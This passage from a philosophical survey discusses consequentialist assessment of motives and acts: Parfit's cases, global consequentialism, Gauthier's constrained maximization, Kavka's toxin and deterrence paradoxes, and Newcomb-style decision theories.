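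Parfit replies that the plausible part of "ought implies can" is about blame. It is hard to believe that someone could deserve blame whatever she did and whatever she had done before. Consequentialism does not imply this, because Clare can always avoid acting in a way that deserves blame, even though she cannot always avoid acting wrongly. He concedes that some readers will want a fuller reply, and points out that some of consequentialism's strongest opponents also believe that people can face situations where they cannot avoid acting wrongly.

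This reply needs a clear account of deserving blame. Consequentialists judge blaming, like any other act, by its effects. Blaming Clare might weaken a love that she ought to keep, and, as Parfit notes, people who constantly hear blame may stop taking it seriously. But whether blame is useful and whether someone deserves it are separate questions. Blaming a nurse for a death she did not cause might make a whole hospital more careful, but she still would not deserve it. To satisfy the objector, the reply must show that Clare does not deserve blame, not just that blaming her would do no good.

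### My Moral Corruption

Parfit argues that a moral theory can imply that someone ought to cause their own wrongdoing, which some people deny. He thinks his case My Moral Corruption should persuade even those who reject consequentialism. A man has a public career that any scandal would wreck. A criminal he once exposed wants revenge, and threatens to have the man's children killed unless he does something obscene on film. The criminal will later be able to make him help with minor crimes by threatening to send the film to a journalist. The man is as good as most people but no saint. He would help with these crimes to save his career, though he would not do anything very wrong. He has good reason to believe that his children will die if he refuses to be filmed and will live if he agrees.

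He ought to agree. A government may do well to refuse such demands as a matter of policy, but that does not justify letting his children die. He acts wrongly when he later helps the criminal, however, because he could refuse and accept losing his career. Most people who reject consequentialism would accept both judgements, so they cannot object that, under consequentialism, people sometimes ought to do things that will lead them to act wrongly.

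The man could lose his disposition to help the criminal by giving up his career. Parfit rules this out by supposing that the criminal would then kill the children. If the man keeps his career but refuses to help, the criminal will only release the film. So the man ought to acquire this disposition, and it would be wrong for him to lose it, but he still acts wrongly when he acts on it. The case refutes the claim that an act cannot be wrong if it comes from such a disposition.

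Clare's case differs from the man's. The man can do everything he ought to do, since he can let the criminal make the film and later refuse to help, even though he would lose his career. We can foresee that he will act wrongly, but he could avoid it. If Parfit is right about human psychology, Clare cannot both keep her love and always act as if she did not have it. So someone could agree with everything Parfit says about the man and still deny that a moral theory can put a person in Clare's position.

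The example is also a problem for Clare's excuse. If acts are blameless whenever they come from a motive that it would be wrong to lose, the man deserves no blame for helping a criminal in order to protect his own career. That seems too generous, since his children are in no danger if he refuses and he is not thinking of them when he agrees. A better excuse for Clare would be based on the content of her motive. She acts out of love for her child and has no ill will towards the stranger.

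### Judging motives and acts by the same standard

Parfit judges both Clare's love and her act by their consequences, and reaches opposite conclusions about them. *Global consequentialism* extends this treatment to everything open to moral assessment. Ord takes the name from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who define the right act as the best act, the right motives as the best motives, and so on for anything else. Shelly Kagan's examples of things to assess include the weather, sewer systems and suns. Julia Driver defends a more moderate version. So does Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, who applies the test only to things that can properly be called right or wrong. Greaves thinks that these may include decision procedures, character traits and public moral codes, and that most real-life consequentialists have held roughly this view.

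Some versions use "right" and "ought" only for acts, and call everything else better or worse. Others say that a person *ought* to have certain motives. Ord points out that people do talk this way, as when they tell someone he ought to be more considerate. However, suppose Maxwell could kill any of several people, and killing Helen would do the least harm. On Pettit and Smith's definition, Helen is the right person for him to kill, but it does not follow that he ought to kill her, because killing nobody would be better.

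The most common objection to global consequentialism is that it is inconsistent. In an example from Adams, Jack visits the cathedral at Chartres, eager to see as much of it as he can. He stays too long. It would have been better to see the most interesting parts and leave early. But if he had been the sort of visitor who wanted only to make the best use of his time, he would have enjoyed the cathedral much less. The objection runs as follows:

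1. Jack ought to have his eager motive.
2. Jack ought to leave early.
3. If he has the eager motive, he cannot leave early.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, he ought to do both.
5. If a person ought to do something, he can do it.

The first, second and fourth claims together imply that Jack ought to be eager and leave early. The fifth then implies that he can, which contradicts the third.

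Greaves concludes that global consequentialism has an adequate reply to this objection. Others have debated the fourth claim, which philosophers call *agglomeration*. Bart Streumer had argued that one variety of consequentialism is false because it falsely implies that blameless wrongdoing is possible. Brown (2005), in *Blameless Wrongdoing and Agglomeration*, replied that this argument relies on agglomeration without stating it. Streumer (2005), in *Semi-global Consequentialism and Blameless Wrongdoing*, conceded this but denied that rejecting agglomeration is enough to rescue the view. Even without agglomeration, Jack still has two obligations he cannot fulfil together, and he may reasonably want to know which to give up.

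Some figures help to locate the conflict:

| Jack's motive | What he does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | Stays | 100 |
| Eager | Leaves early | 105 |
| Efficient | Leaves early | 80 |

His eagerness seems the best motive because it leads to 100, while efficiency leads to 80. Leaving early seems the best act because, for an eager visitor, it leads to 105 instead of 100. If he could have been eager and still left early, the third claim in the argument is false, and he has done something mildly wrong that he could have avoided. If he could not, leaving early would have required him to be an efficient visitor, and the visit would have been worth 80. Staying was then part of the best visit open to him, and it seems odd to call it wrong.

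A defender of the two separate verdicts can reply that we should judge an act by its consequences. Jack's enjoyment that morning does not depend on whether he leaves at three in the afternoon, so losing it should not count against leaving. This is the ordinary way to assess acts, and Parfit needs it to call Clare's act wrong. But we then fault the act for falling short of something that the person, given how she was, could not do. In *Doing the Best We Can't*, a thesis defending global consequentialism, Gitlesen (2016) treats this problem as a conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

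Feldman's *world consequentialism*, which Ord describes as the most developed form of the global view, avoids the conflict. At any time, several complete futures are open to a person. She ought to bring about whatever is true in all the best of them, provided it is in her power. She can therefore always fulfil all her obligations together, since she would do so in any of those best futures. If Jack can be eager and leave early, he ought to do both; otherwise, he ought to be eager and stay. Obligations can change as options close. In one of Ord's examples, a patient needs two doses of the same drug, a week apart, and drug A is slightly better than drug B. At first, the doctor ought to give A both times. If she gives B the first time, she then ought to give B again, because mixing the drugs would kill the patient.

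### Whether later choices are fixed or open

Under world consequentialism, what a person ought to do depends on which futures she *could* bring about, including those she would not in fact bring about. It is therefore a form of *possibilism*, on which a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she could perform over the rest of her life. Under *actualism*, what she ought to do depends on what would actually happen after each option, including what she would freely choose to do next.

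*Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem* (Timmerman 2019) illustrates the difference with a case about Sally, who has $500 and wants a concert ticket. If she buys it today, the profits will save two lives. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she can give it to a charity that would save three. But she knows that if she waits, she will buy the ticket tomorrow instead, when buying it would save nobody.

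| Sally's choice today | Lives she could save | Lives she would save |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 2 | 2 |
| Keep the money | 3 | 0 |

Possibilists say she should keep the money, and actualists say she should buy the ticket. If she were unsure what she would do tomorrow and had a probability *p* of giving the money away, keeping it would save 3*p* lives on average, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above two-thirds.

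Timmerman finds both answers unacceptable. Actualism frees Sally from any obligation to save the three people, whom she could easily save, just because she is selfish. In another version, buying the ticket saves nobody on either day, but the three people would die more painfully if she bought it tomorrow. Actualism then implies that she should buy it today, and she can claim to have met all her moral obligations. Possibilism implies that she should keep her money in the original case, even though everyone can foresee that all three will die as a result.

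His solution combines a possibilist criterion of rightness with an actualist decision procedure. Sally is morally obliged to keep the money and give it away tomorrow, but since she will not, the practical advice is to buy the ticket today. By following this advice, she does something wrong to keep herself from doing something worse. Unlike Clare, she may well deserve blame, because only her own selfishness prevents her from saving all three.

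Most arguments for indirect application take an actualist view of the agent's future. For example, a strict rule against lying is worth having because the agent would misuse permission to lie. A possibilist could say that she ought to have the permission and use it properly, which would leave much less need for rules. Timmerman's combination keeps the rule as practical advice but allows that the agent acts wrongly when the rule leads her to pass over a better act she could have done. Clare can likewise plan on the assumption that she will favour her child, and need not think she is right each time she does.

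Ord proposes instead that a claim about what someone ought to do is always relative to certain alternatives. Brian is deciding whether to stay at home or go to the pub. Staying at home and working would be best, but if he stays he will slump in front of the television, which would be worse than going to the pub. Ord says Brian ought to go to the pub rather than stay at home, and also ought to stay at home and work rather than go to the pub. These claims are consistent because they compare different options. Similarly, Clare ought to love her child rather than be impartial, and ought to help the stranger rather than benefit her child. Ord thinks the person asking what someone ought to do may have to settle which alternatives are relevant. But Clare is the one asking, and she may not know which comparison should guide her.

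### Whether global consequentialism adds anything

Even a consistent version of global consequentialism might be unnecessary. In *Beyond action*, Ord argues that global consequentialism can adequately assess people's motives and ways of deciding, while act consequentialism and rule consequentialism cannot. A blog post, *Ord on global consequentialism* (2009), objects that none of the benefits he lists is unique to the view. Greaves thinks it is unclear whether global consequentialism improves on a theory that just stresses how good or bad things of every kind are.

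Thornley makes the most detailed case against it in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*. Sarah, a doctor, secretly kills a healthy person who has no family or friends, and uses the organs to save five patients. Act consequentialists say that she did the right thing, but even those who agree may feel that something is wrong. Global consequentialists can explain that Sarah did the right act from the wrong motives, since ruthless people do harm in most other situations. Act consequentialists apply "right" and "wrong" only to acts, so they seem to have nothing to criticise.

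Act consequentialists could say that Sarah's motives are *bad*. Thornley grants that this may not satisfy someone who asked what motives she *ought* to have. They can instead turn claims about having motives into claims about acquiring them, so that "Sarah ought to have compassionate motives" becomes "Sarah ought to develop compassionate motives". But developing them takes time and practice. If she started now by sparing the donor, the five patients would die and she would still be ruthless for a while. So at the moment of the killing, starting to develop compassionate motives is not what she ought to do.

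Thornley's solution is to look at the rest of Sarah's life. People tend to become ruthless by acting ruthlessly, and ruthless people are more likely to act ruthlessly again. If extremely ruthless people are also more likely to kill the donor, the killing is evidence that Sarah has acted wrongly on ordinary days and will do so again. Suppose that 1 doctor in 1,000 is extremely ruthless, and that half of them would kill the donor, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the other doctors. A doctor who kills the donor is then about 83 per cent likely to be extremely ruthless. An act consequentialist can therefore approve of the killing and still be uneasy about Sarah because of her other acts.

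If motives and acts are not connected in these ways, this explanation fails, but so does the global consequentialist's. Ruthless motives would do no harm on ordinary days if they never affected what Sarah did then. They might still make her life less enjoyable, and Thornley replies that she probably acted wrongly in the past by failing to develop kinder ones. In the hardest case, Sarah exists only for a moment and does the right act, but compassion would have given her more joy. Global consequentialism implies that her motives are wrong. Thornley thinks they are merely unfortunate, because she did not choose them and has no time to change them.

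A variation on the case is harder for both theories. Suppose that Sarah has always been kind, that a head injury made her ruthless last night, and that she will die just after the operation. She has no record of wrong acts and will have no chance to commit any later, so Thornley's explanation gives no reason for unease. The global consequentialist can't explain unease either, because if the only effect of her ruthlessness is to save four more lives than compassion would have, it is the best motive for her to have that day. Anyone still uneasy must object to her state of mind itself.

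### Fitting and fortunate ways of deciding

This objection is about what Chappell calls *fittingness*. A motive or way of deciding is *fitting* if it responds properly to the things that the moral theory says matter. It is *fortunate* if it is good to have, usually because of its effects. In his demon example, the desire for others to suffer is fortunate because it saves the world, but it is not fitting. The fittingness of a person's motives can also change over time. Someone who takes the demon's pill out of concern for everyone has a fitting motive when taking it and a malicious one afterwards.

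The rescue crew's plain rule of driving to the nearer site may be the best it could have, even though following it is not always a fitting response. It is fitting when the crew does not know which site is better. When the crew knows that the farther site is better and still follows the rule, it is not responding to what matters most in that call. Whether Sarah's state of mind is fitting depends largely on why she kills. If she cares about the donor as much as about each of her patients, a consequentialist has to accept that it is fitting. If she cares nothing for the donor, it is unfitting, even when it does only good.

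Chappell thinks that consequentialists have often missed a serious objection because they consider only what is fortunate. Critics complain that a perfectly consequentialist agent would be incapable of real friendship or love. Consequentialists usually answer that their theory is a criterion of rightness, and that it recommends having friends and loving one's children. But this shows only that love is fortunate. The critics may mean that a mother who cares more for her own child is not defective, and that a theory is mistaken if it treats her love as a useful fault. A consequentialist could accept that Clare's love is a useful fault, or try to show that the fitting response to other people's value includes special love for some of them. A consequentialist could also deny that minds can be fitting or unfitting at all, but then could not say that anything is wrong with the malicious person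 in the demon example.

Another option is to limit what consequentialism covers. As Thornley notes, someone can be a consequentialist about acts and judge motives by whether they are fitting. Brian McElwee argues in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* (2020) that consequentialism should be only a theory of how we ought to act, and that other ethical questions need non-consequentialist answers. On such a view, Clare's act may be wrong because of its results, but whether she deserves blame depends on how it is reasonable to feel about a mother who puts her child first. The man who saves his career by helping a criminal can then deserve blame, even though it would be wrong for him to lose the disposition he acts on.

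## Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Clare needs an excuse only if she did something wrong. The *transfer claim* holds that an act is rational or right because it comes from the best disposition or rule, which implies that she may have done nothing wrong. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier defended the claim as applied to rationality, hoping to show that even a purely self-interested person acts rationally when she keeps an agreement that she would gain by breaking.

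### Constrained maximization

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. After the harvest the first farmer will sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. In figures Gauthier attaches to a later version of the story, harvesting alone is worth 5 to the first farmer, harvesting together is worth 8, and taking his neighbour's help without returning it is worth 10. Once he has had the help, returning it would only leave him 2 worse off. The neighbour can work this out and refuses to help, so the first farmer gets 5.

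The farmer could have had 8 if he could have sincerely assured his neighbour that he would return the help. But Gauthier thinks nobody can sincerely give such an assurance while expecting to have sufficient reason to break it, so a farmer who considers only the future effects of each act cannot give one. Gauthier concludes that this farmer is wrong about what reasons he has, since reasoning this way makes his life go worse.

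In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called such a person a *straightforward maximizer*. A *constrained maximizer* also looks after his own interests, but he keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the book's main argument, which we can set out in five steps:

1. People are "translucent": others can often tell how they are disposed, though not always.
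2. Constrained maximizers will therefore gain access to agreements from which others exclude straightforward maximizers.
3. So it is better for a person to be a constrained maximizer.
4. A disposition is rational if having it is best for the person who has it.
5. An act is rational if it results from a rational disposition.

The stranded driver's night in the desert illustrates the first three steps. The step Parfit rejects is the fifth, the transfer claim. On the standard view of self-interest, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. On this view too, the farmer should become trustworthy if he can. It differs from Gauthier's view only on whether the farmer, once trustworthy, acts rationally when he helps his neighbour.

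### Three versions of the claim

A disposition can be good for someone at one time and bad at another. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore asks when it has to be good for the act to be rational. He distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's claim. It is rational to act on a disposition:

- **(A)** if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better;
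- **(B)** if we now have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better;
- **(C)** if we now have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better.

He tests them with a case he calls Your Fatal Threat. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One always carries out her threats, and she plans to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. His only defence is to become someone who always ignores threats, since she will then have no reason to make them. He succeeds, but she has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Version (A) implies it is rational for him to refuse, although he knows that refusing will kill him.

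Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later moved to (B). The man no longer has reason to think that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better, so (B) does not support refusing. Parfit then changes the story. Suppose the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and rescuers have just landed on the beach and will soon free him. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better by giving him those extra years, so (B) implies that he should keep his coconut and die just before his rescue.

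Version (C) avoids this, since the disposition is now disastrous. But it no longer supports keeping every agreement. Being trustworthy helps the farmer while he is negotiating with his neighbour. When the time comes to return the help, he is about to leave for Florida and will make no more agreements there. His trustworthiness now makes him worse off by 2 and brings him no benefit, so (C) implies that it is rational to break his word. It implies the same about any promise that a person could break quickly and in secret.

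| Version | Refuse the coconut | Refuse it, if the disposition once saved his life | Keep a promise he could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| (B) | No support | Rational | Rational |
| (C) | No support | No support | No support |

Gauthier needs a version that supports keeping the promise without supporting either refusal. He could point out that neighbours would notice if the farmer's trustworthiness was going to lapse at the end of the harvest. That is a good reason to acquire lasting trustworthiness, but the reason concerns the time when the farmer acquires it, so Gauthier is back to (A) or (B).

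Gauthier might also say that a truly trustworthy person is *unable* to break her promise, and that an act cannot be rational if one cannot do it. Parfit answers that the man on the island may be equally unable to hand over the coconut. This inability may protect him from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make getting himself killed rational.

### The father who burns his manuscripts

Version (C) does fit the father who drank a drug to make himself briefly irrational when a robber threatened his children. Gauthier held that the father was rational to take the drug, and that the crazy things he then did were rational too. Those acts persuaded the robber that threats were useless, so they were good for the father by anyone's standard.

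Parfit removes this benefit from the case. Suppose the robber sees the father take the drug and already knows what it does. While the robber prepares to leave, the father burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts achieve nothing, but they come from a disposition that it is in his interests to have at that moment, so on Gauthier's view they are rational. The father is trying to frustrate his own aims. Parfit points out that even Hume, who allowed people to have almost any aims, expected a rational agent to try to achieve them.

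Parfit regards the father's acts as unwelcome side effects of a good policy. For the policy to work, the father must be in a certain state when the robber looks at him, but the manuscripts need not burn. Similarly, for the farmer's agreement to work, he must be trustworthy when the neighbour decides whether to help. By the time the farmer returns the help, he already has everything his trustworthiness could gain him.

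But the farmer committed himself to returning the help, while the father never committed himself to burning anything, and this difference might matter to Gauthier. A narrower transfer claim could cover only acts that carry out a commitment, and Gauthier's 1994 article defends a claim of roughly this kind.

### Whether a useful view of rationality is true

Gauthier originally argued for his view by starting from the standard one. People can change their view of rationality, and he thought that those who adopted his would be better off. On the standard view, it would therefore be rational for them to adopt it, and he concluded from this that his view was correct.

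Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an objection to Gauthier's view. If the standard view is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard view is false, its implications about what people should believe do not matter. Either way, those implications do not support Gauthier's view.

Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard view and argued directly that people would do better to accept his own. Parfit replies that this is a practical reason to hold a belief and does not bear on whether the belief is true. A demon might reward everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear pink bow ties. Gauthier discussed such a demon and agreed that the beliefs it rewarded would still be false. Also, one person might benefit from a belief about rationality and another from its opposite, but the two beliefs could not both be true.

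In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier replies to a similar objector by denying that acts are like beliefs. Beliefs have a standard, truth, that doesn't depend on how anyone investigates, and methods of investigation are good if they tend to reach it. The objector assumes that acts also have an independent standard, making one's life go as well as possible from now on, and judges ways of deliberating by whether they select acts that meet it. Gauthier would instead judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, counting the effects of the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as those of the acts it selects. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating supports it.

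Kagan's objection does not apply to this argument, because the argument starts from an aim that both sides accept, that one's life should go well. They disagree about how that aim gives a person reasons. Gauthier admits that his objector's position is formally consistent, but argues that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an alternative account would not. This is unlikely to persuade Parfit, who thinks a theory can recommend another way of deciding without failing in its own terms.

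### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) presents a case that isolates the disputed step. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she can then change her mind.

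She would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day if that earned her a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Since she can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink. Planning to form the intention now and drop it later does not work, because someone who plans to drop an intention does not really have it. The contract also rules out hiring a hypnotist or making a side agreement that would penalise her for not drinking.

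Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control. If they were commands that people give themselves, a person offered a million dollars to intend something by midnight could simply issue the command then. He thinks they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for *acting*, while the million dollars is only a reason for *intending*. In his view, intentions depend on reasons for action much as beliefs depend on evidence, and people cannot believe something just because somebody pays them to.

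Gauthier agrees that a rational person can intend to drink the toxin only if she thinks drinking it will be rational. He infers that drinking it will be rational, and he would drink it. He imagines that she could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this, the money would be worth the discomfort. She could get the same money without the night on the couch by deciding to drink, so Gauthier thinks deciding to drink must be rational too.

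His objector can accept all this. Making up her mind would be best, if she could do it, and so would being tied to the couch. But if she were tied to the couch, she would have no decision to make in the morning, whereas if she has only made up her mind, she must still decide whether to lift the glass. The objector denies that she has any reason to lift it. Gauthier answers that it would be "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". Kavka and Parfit could also agree with that, since it is a claim about what sort of person to be.

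In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) considers the suggestion that implanting an intention means implanting a desire to carry it out, which would make carrying it out rational. He replies that drinking would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy the new desire but would not serve her desires taken as a whole.

### Intending to retaliate

The stakes are much higher in the case that led Kavka to the puzzle. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a country that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. It fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff, so it must really intend to retaliate. Yet if the attack came, retaliating would be wrong. It would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the post-war world, but Kavka thinks the deaths of many millions of innocent people would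 clearly outweigh these benefits.

Suppose that an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation would kill another 50 million. A sincere intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected number of deaths is 10 million without the intention (0.2 × 50 million) and 1 million with it (0.01 × 100 million). Forming the intention saves 9 million lives on average, but carrying it out would kill another 50 million after deterrence had failed.

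Kavka assumes that when so much is at stake, people should do what has the highest expected value, provided that there is at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that forming the intention to retaliate is right and acting on it would be wrong. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle is very plausible in ordinary cases, since a man who plans a murder is no better if his victim dies of a heart attack first. But most intentions matter mainly because of the acts they lead to, whereas an intention to retaliate has effects of its own, and if it deters the attack, nobody carries it out.

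A second paradox follows, because a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate. He would know that he would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. If he did not treat them as conclusive, he would not be good, and if he treated them as conclusive but was disposed to ignore them, he would not be rational. He may therefore have to corrupt himself, for instance through a re-education programme that makes him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka thinks corrupting himself could be right, and that a leader who was already vengeful might be wrong to reform. He imagines one leader who refuses to corrupt himself, another who succeeds, and a third who sincerely tries and fails. People tend to admire the third most, though he is the only one who fails at what he sets out to do.

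Philosophers have responded in three ways. Anthony Kenny argued that intending to retaliate is wrong because retaliating would be wrong. Gauthier argued in a 1984 article that carrying out the intention can be rational because forming it can be. He added that people who accept a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis sided with Kavka and judged the intention and the act separately. He saw no inconsistency in approving of one act today and condemning another tomorrow. Parfit adds that the policy doesn't require retaliation, since retaliation happens only if the policy fails.

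Lewis gives the same answer about the people involved. Officers who stand ready to retaliate are protecting their country in the best way available, and are also prepared to massacre people who have done nothing to them. He thinks they are a strange mixture of good and evil, and that only a believer in the Last Judgement needs a single verdict on the whole person. He also insists that the case has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised. Kavka likewise expects few real cases to meet all his conditions, because a bluff usually has a good chance of working.

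### When a commitment turns out badly

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his general defence of deterrence. He held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never made one. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test because he ends up with 8, whereas harvesting alone would give him 5. The woman who drinks the toxin also passes, since she is a million dollars richer.

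Threats usually fail the test. In another of Gauthier's farming stories, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he will have no usable lane. He would have been better off never making the threat, because he would then have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having none. So carrying out the threat would be irrational, and a rational person who knew this could not make it sincerely.

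The test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that returning the help will leave the farmer with 0. On average, giving his word and keeping it is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, which is still better than 5. But if that happens, keeping his word leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so the test does not require him to keep it. His neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if each harvests alone and 0 if he does not return her help. With a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, she can expect an average of only 8 from helping him, so she harvests alone.

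To solve this, Gauthier applies the test to a general policy instead of a single commitment. Suppose a firm has a policy of threatening competitors who cut their prices. Nine threats succeed and gain the firm 5 each, and one fails and costs 20 to carry out. The firm is 25 better off than with no policy, so it is rational to carry out even the failed threat. An "apocalyptic" threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person carrying it out, remains irrational because no past gains could make up for it.

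This revision accommodates ordinary threats and risky promises, but it weakens Gauthier's case against the standard view. He had objected that a rational person should not have to find ways around her own rationality. Yet on his revised account, someone's rationality might prevent her from making an apocalyptic threat that would save her from serious misfortune. He accepts this, and says that no account of reasons can make a life go best from the standpoint of every moment. But if his own theory can sometimes hinder the people who follow it, showing that the standard view does so too is not enough to refute it.

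### Newcomb's problem and policy-based decision theories

Gauthier's question resembles one in decision theory, the study of how to choose among uncertain outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor with a very good record on such choices has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the person would take both.

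| | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each kind of person, one-boxers receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxers receive an average of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. One-boxers do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

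*Causal decision theory* compares what each act would bring about. The closed box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the theory recommends taking both. *Evidential decision theory* compares the results one should expect on learning that one had done each act. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so this theory recommends taking only that box.

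Lewis defended two-boxing, arguing that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is much better to *be* a one-boxer. Under causal decision theory, someone should pay up to $979,000 for a pill that would make her a one-boxer, if she could take it before the prediction. The theory would still imply that she was leaving $1,000 behind when she took the single box. Parfit takes the same position on the trustworthy farmer, where the neighbour plays the predictor's role.

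Other philosophers have looked for a theory under which the agent needs no pill. Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, published in 1990, concerns plans with several steps. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts which steps she will be unwilling to take later and considers only plans she expects to complete. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she has adopted it, even at a step she would reject if she considered it afresh. She can therefore return the neighbour's help if she can treat her earlier plan as a reason.

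Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An agent should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the predictor works by modelling how the agent decides, the model computes the same function. The agent should therefore suppose that if the function's output were "one box", the model would have produced the same output and the predictor would have filled the closed box, so she takes one box.

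Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow this theory do better than causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem and better than both rivals in the stranded driver's case. Once the driver is home, paying cannot cause his rescue, and it gives him no evidence of the rescue because he already knows it happened. But the stranger's reading of his face depended on the same function that now decides whether he pays.

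Functional decision theory also differs from evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. Smoking is then evidence that one will get cancer, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it. Functional decision theory recommends smoking to those who enjoy it, because the function's output doesn't affect whether they have the lesion.

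In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent also chooses a whole policy at once. She assesses policies by the probabilities she had before observing anything, and follows the best one whatever she later observes. Suppose that a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so the updateless agent pays, although she now knows that she will get nothing for it. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, she would be released from such a commitment, because on tails it leaves her $100 worse off than if she had made no commitment. On his earlier view, a rational commitment stays binding even when it turns out badly, so she would have to pay.

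### The bomb in the left-hand box

Critics have tested these theories with cases much like Your Fatal Threat. In a 2019 essay, William MacAskill imagined someone who must choose between two open boxes. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will certainly kill her painfully. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left-hand box because she predicted that the person would choose the right-hand one. She would have left the bomb out if she had predicted the opposite. MacAskill says functional decision theory implies that the person should take the box with the bomb, and he thinks this is plainly wrong.

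Defenders of the theory reply that someone disposed to take the left-hand box would find a bomb in it only once in a trillion trillion cases. She would save $100 in all the others, so the risk would be worth accepting in advance. MacAskill's critics and supporters can agree about these odds, but the person in his example is looking at the bomb, so she knows she is in the exceptional case. Parfit's man on the island could have said the same about his choice over the coconut.

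The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a related objection in 2018. Agents who follow functional decision theory refuse to pay blackmailers, which discourages blackmail. But an agent who is blackmailed anyway will accept ruin that a small payment would have prevented. Schwarz thinks it misleading to judge theories by how much their followers win, because the followers face different situations. A one-boxer typically chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer typically chooses between nothing and $1,000. Each would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Functional decision theorists answer that the situation an agent faces depends on how she decides, so a decision theory should take this into account.

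MacAskill also questioned whether there is always a fact about which processes compute the same function. A predictor who simulates someone's reasoning in detail plausibly computes the same function as she does, while one who relies on her nationality, having noticed that people from her country usually take one box, plausibly does not. Many real judgements of character fall in between, and the theory's advice could change abruptly at a boundary that nobody knows how to draw. The neighbour in Gauthier's story may rely on a rough impression of the farmer's honesty, and it is hard to say whether this counts as computing the farmer's decision.

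The choice between these theories affects how often direct and indirect application conflict. Suppose the doctor needs a lift to her clinic, and drivers correctly predict whether she will pay 80 per cent of the time. A policy of paying has an expected value of 720 units, compared with 200 for never paying. If acts are assessed by what they cause, paying on arrival is 100 units worse than not paying, so paying is wrong by her principle even though the best disposition by that principle leads her to pay. If a decision is assessed together with every accurate prediction of it, paying can be the best choice even when she considers only this case. She would then not need the transfer claim, but she would have to accept that an act can be best partly because of a lift she has already had.

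## Whether a good rule makes the act right

Clare's love for her child may be one of the best motives she could have, but Parfit still thinks she acts wrongly when she benefits him instead of a stranger who would gain much more. A rule-consequentialist can disagree, because on this view an act is right if the best rules allow it, and the best rules for a society may well allow parents to put their own children first. This view applies the transfer claim to rules. It resembles Gauthier's claim that a good disposition makes an act rational, but a disposition belongs to one person, whereas many people can share a rule. Rule-consequentialists can therefore appeal to what people achieve together.

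### Rawls on practices

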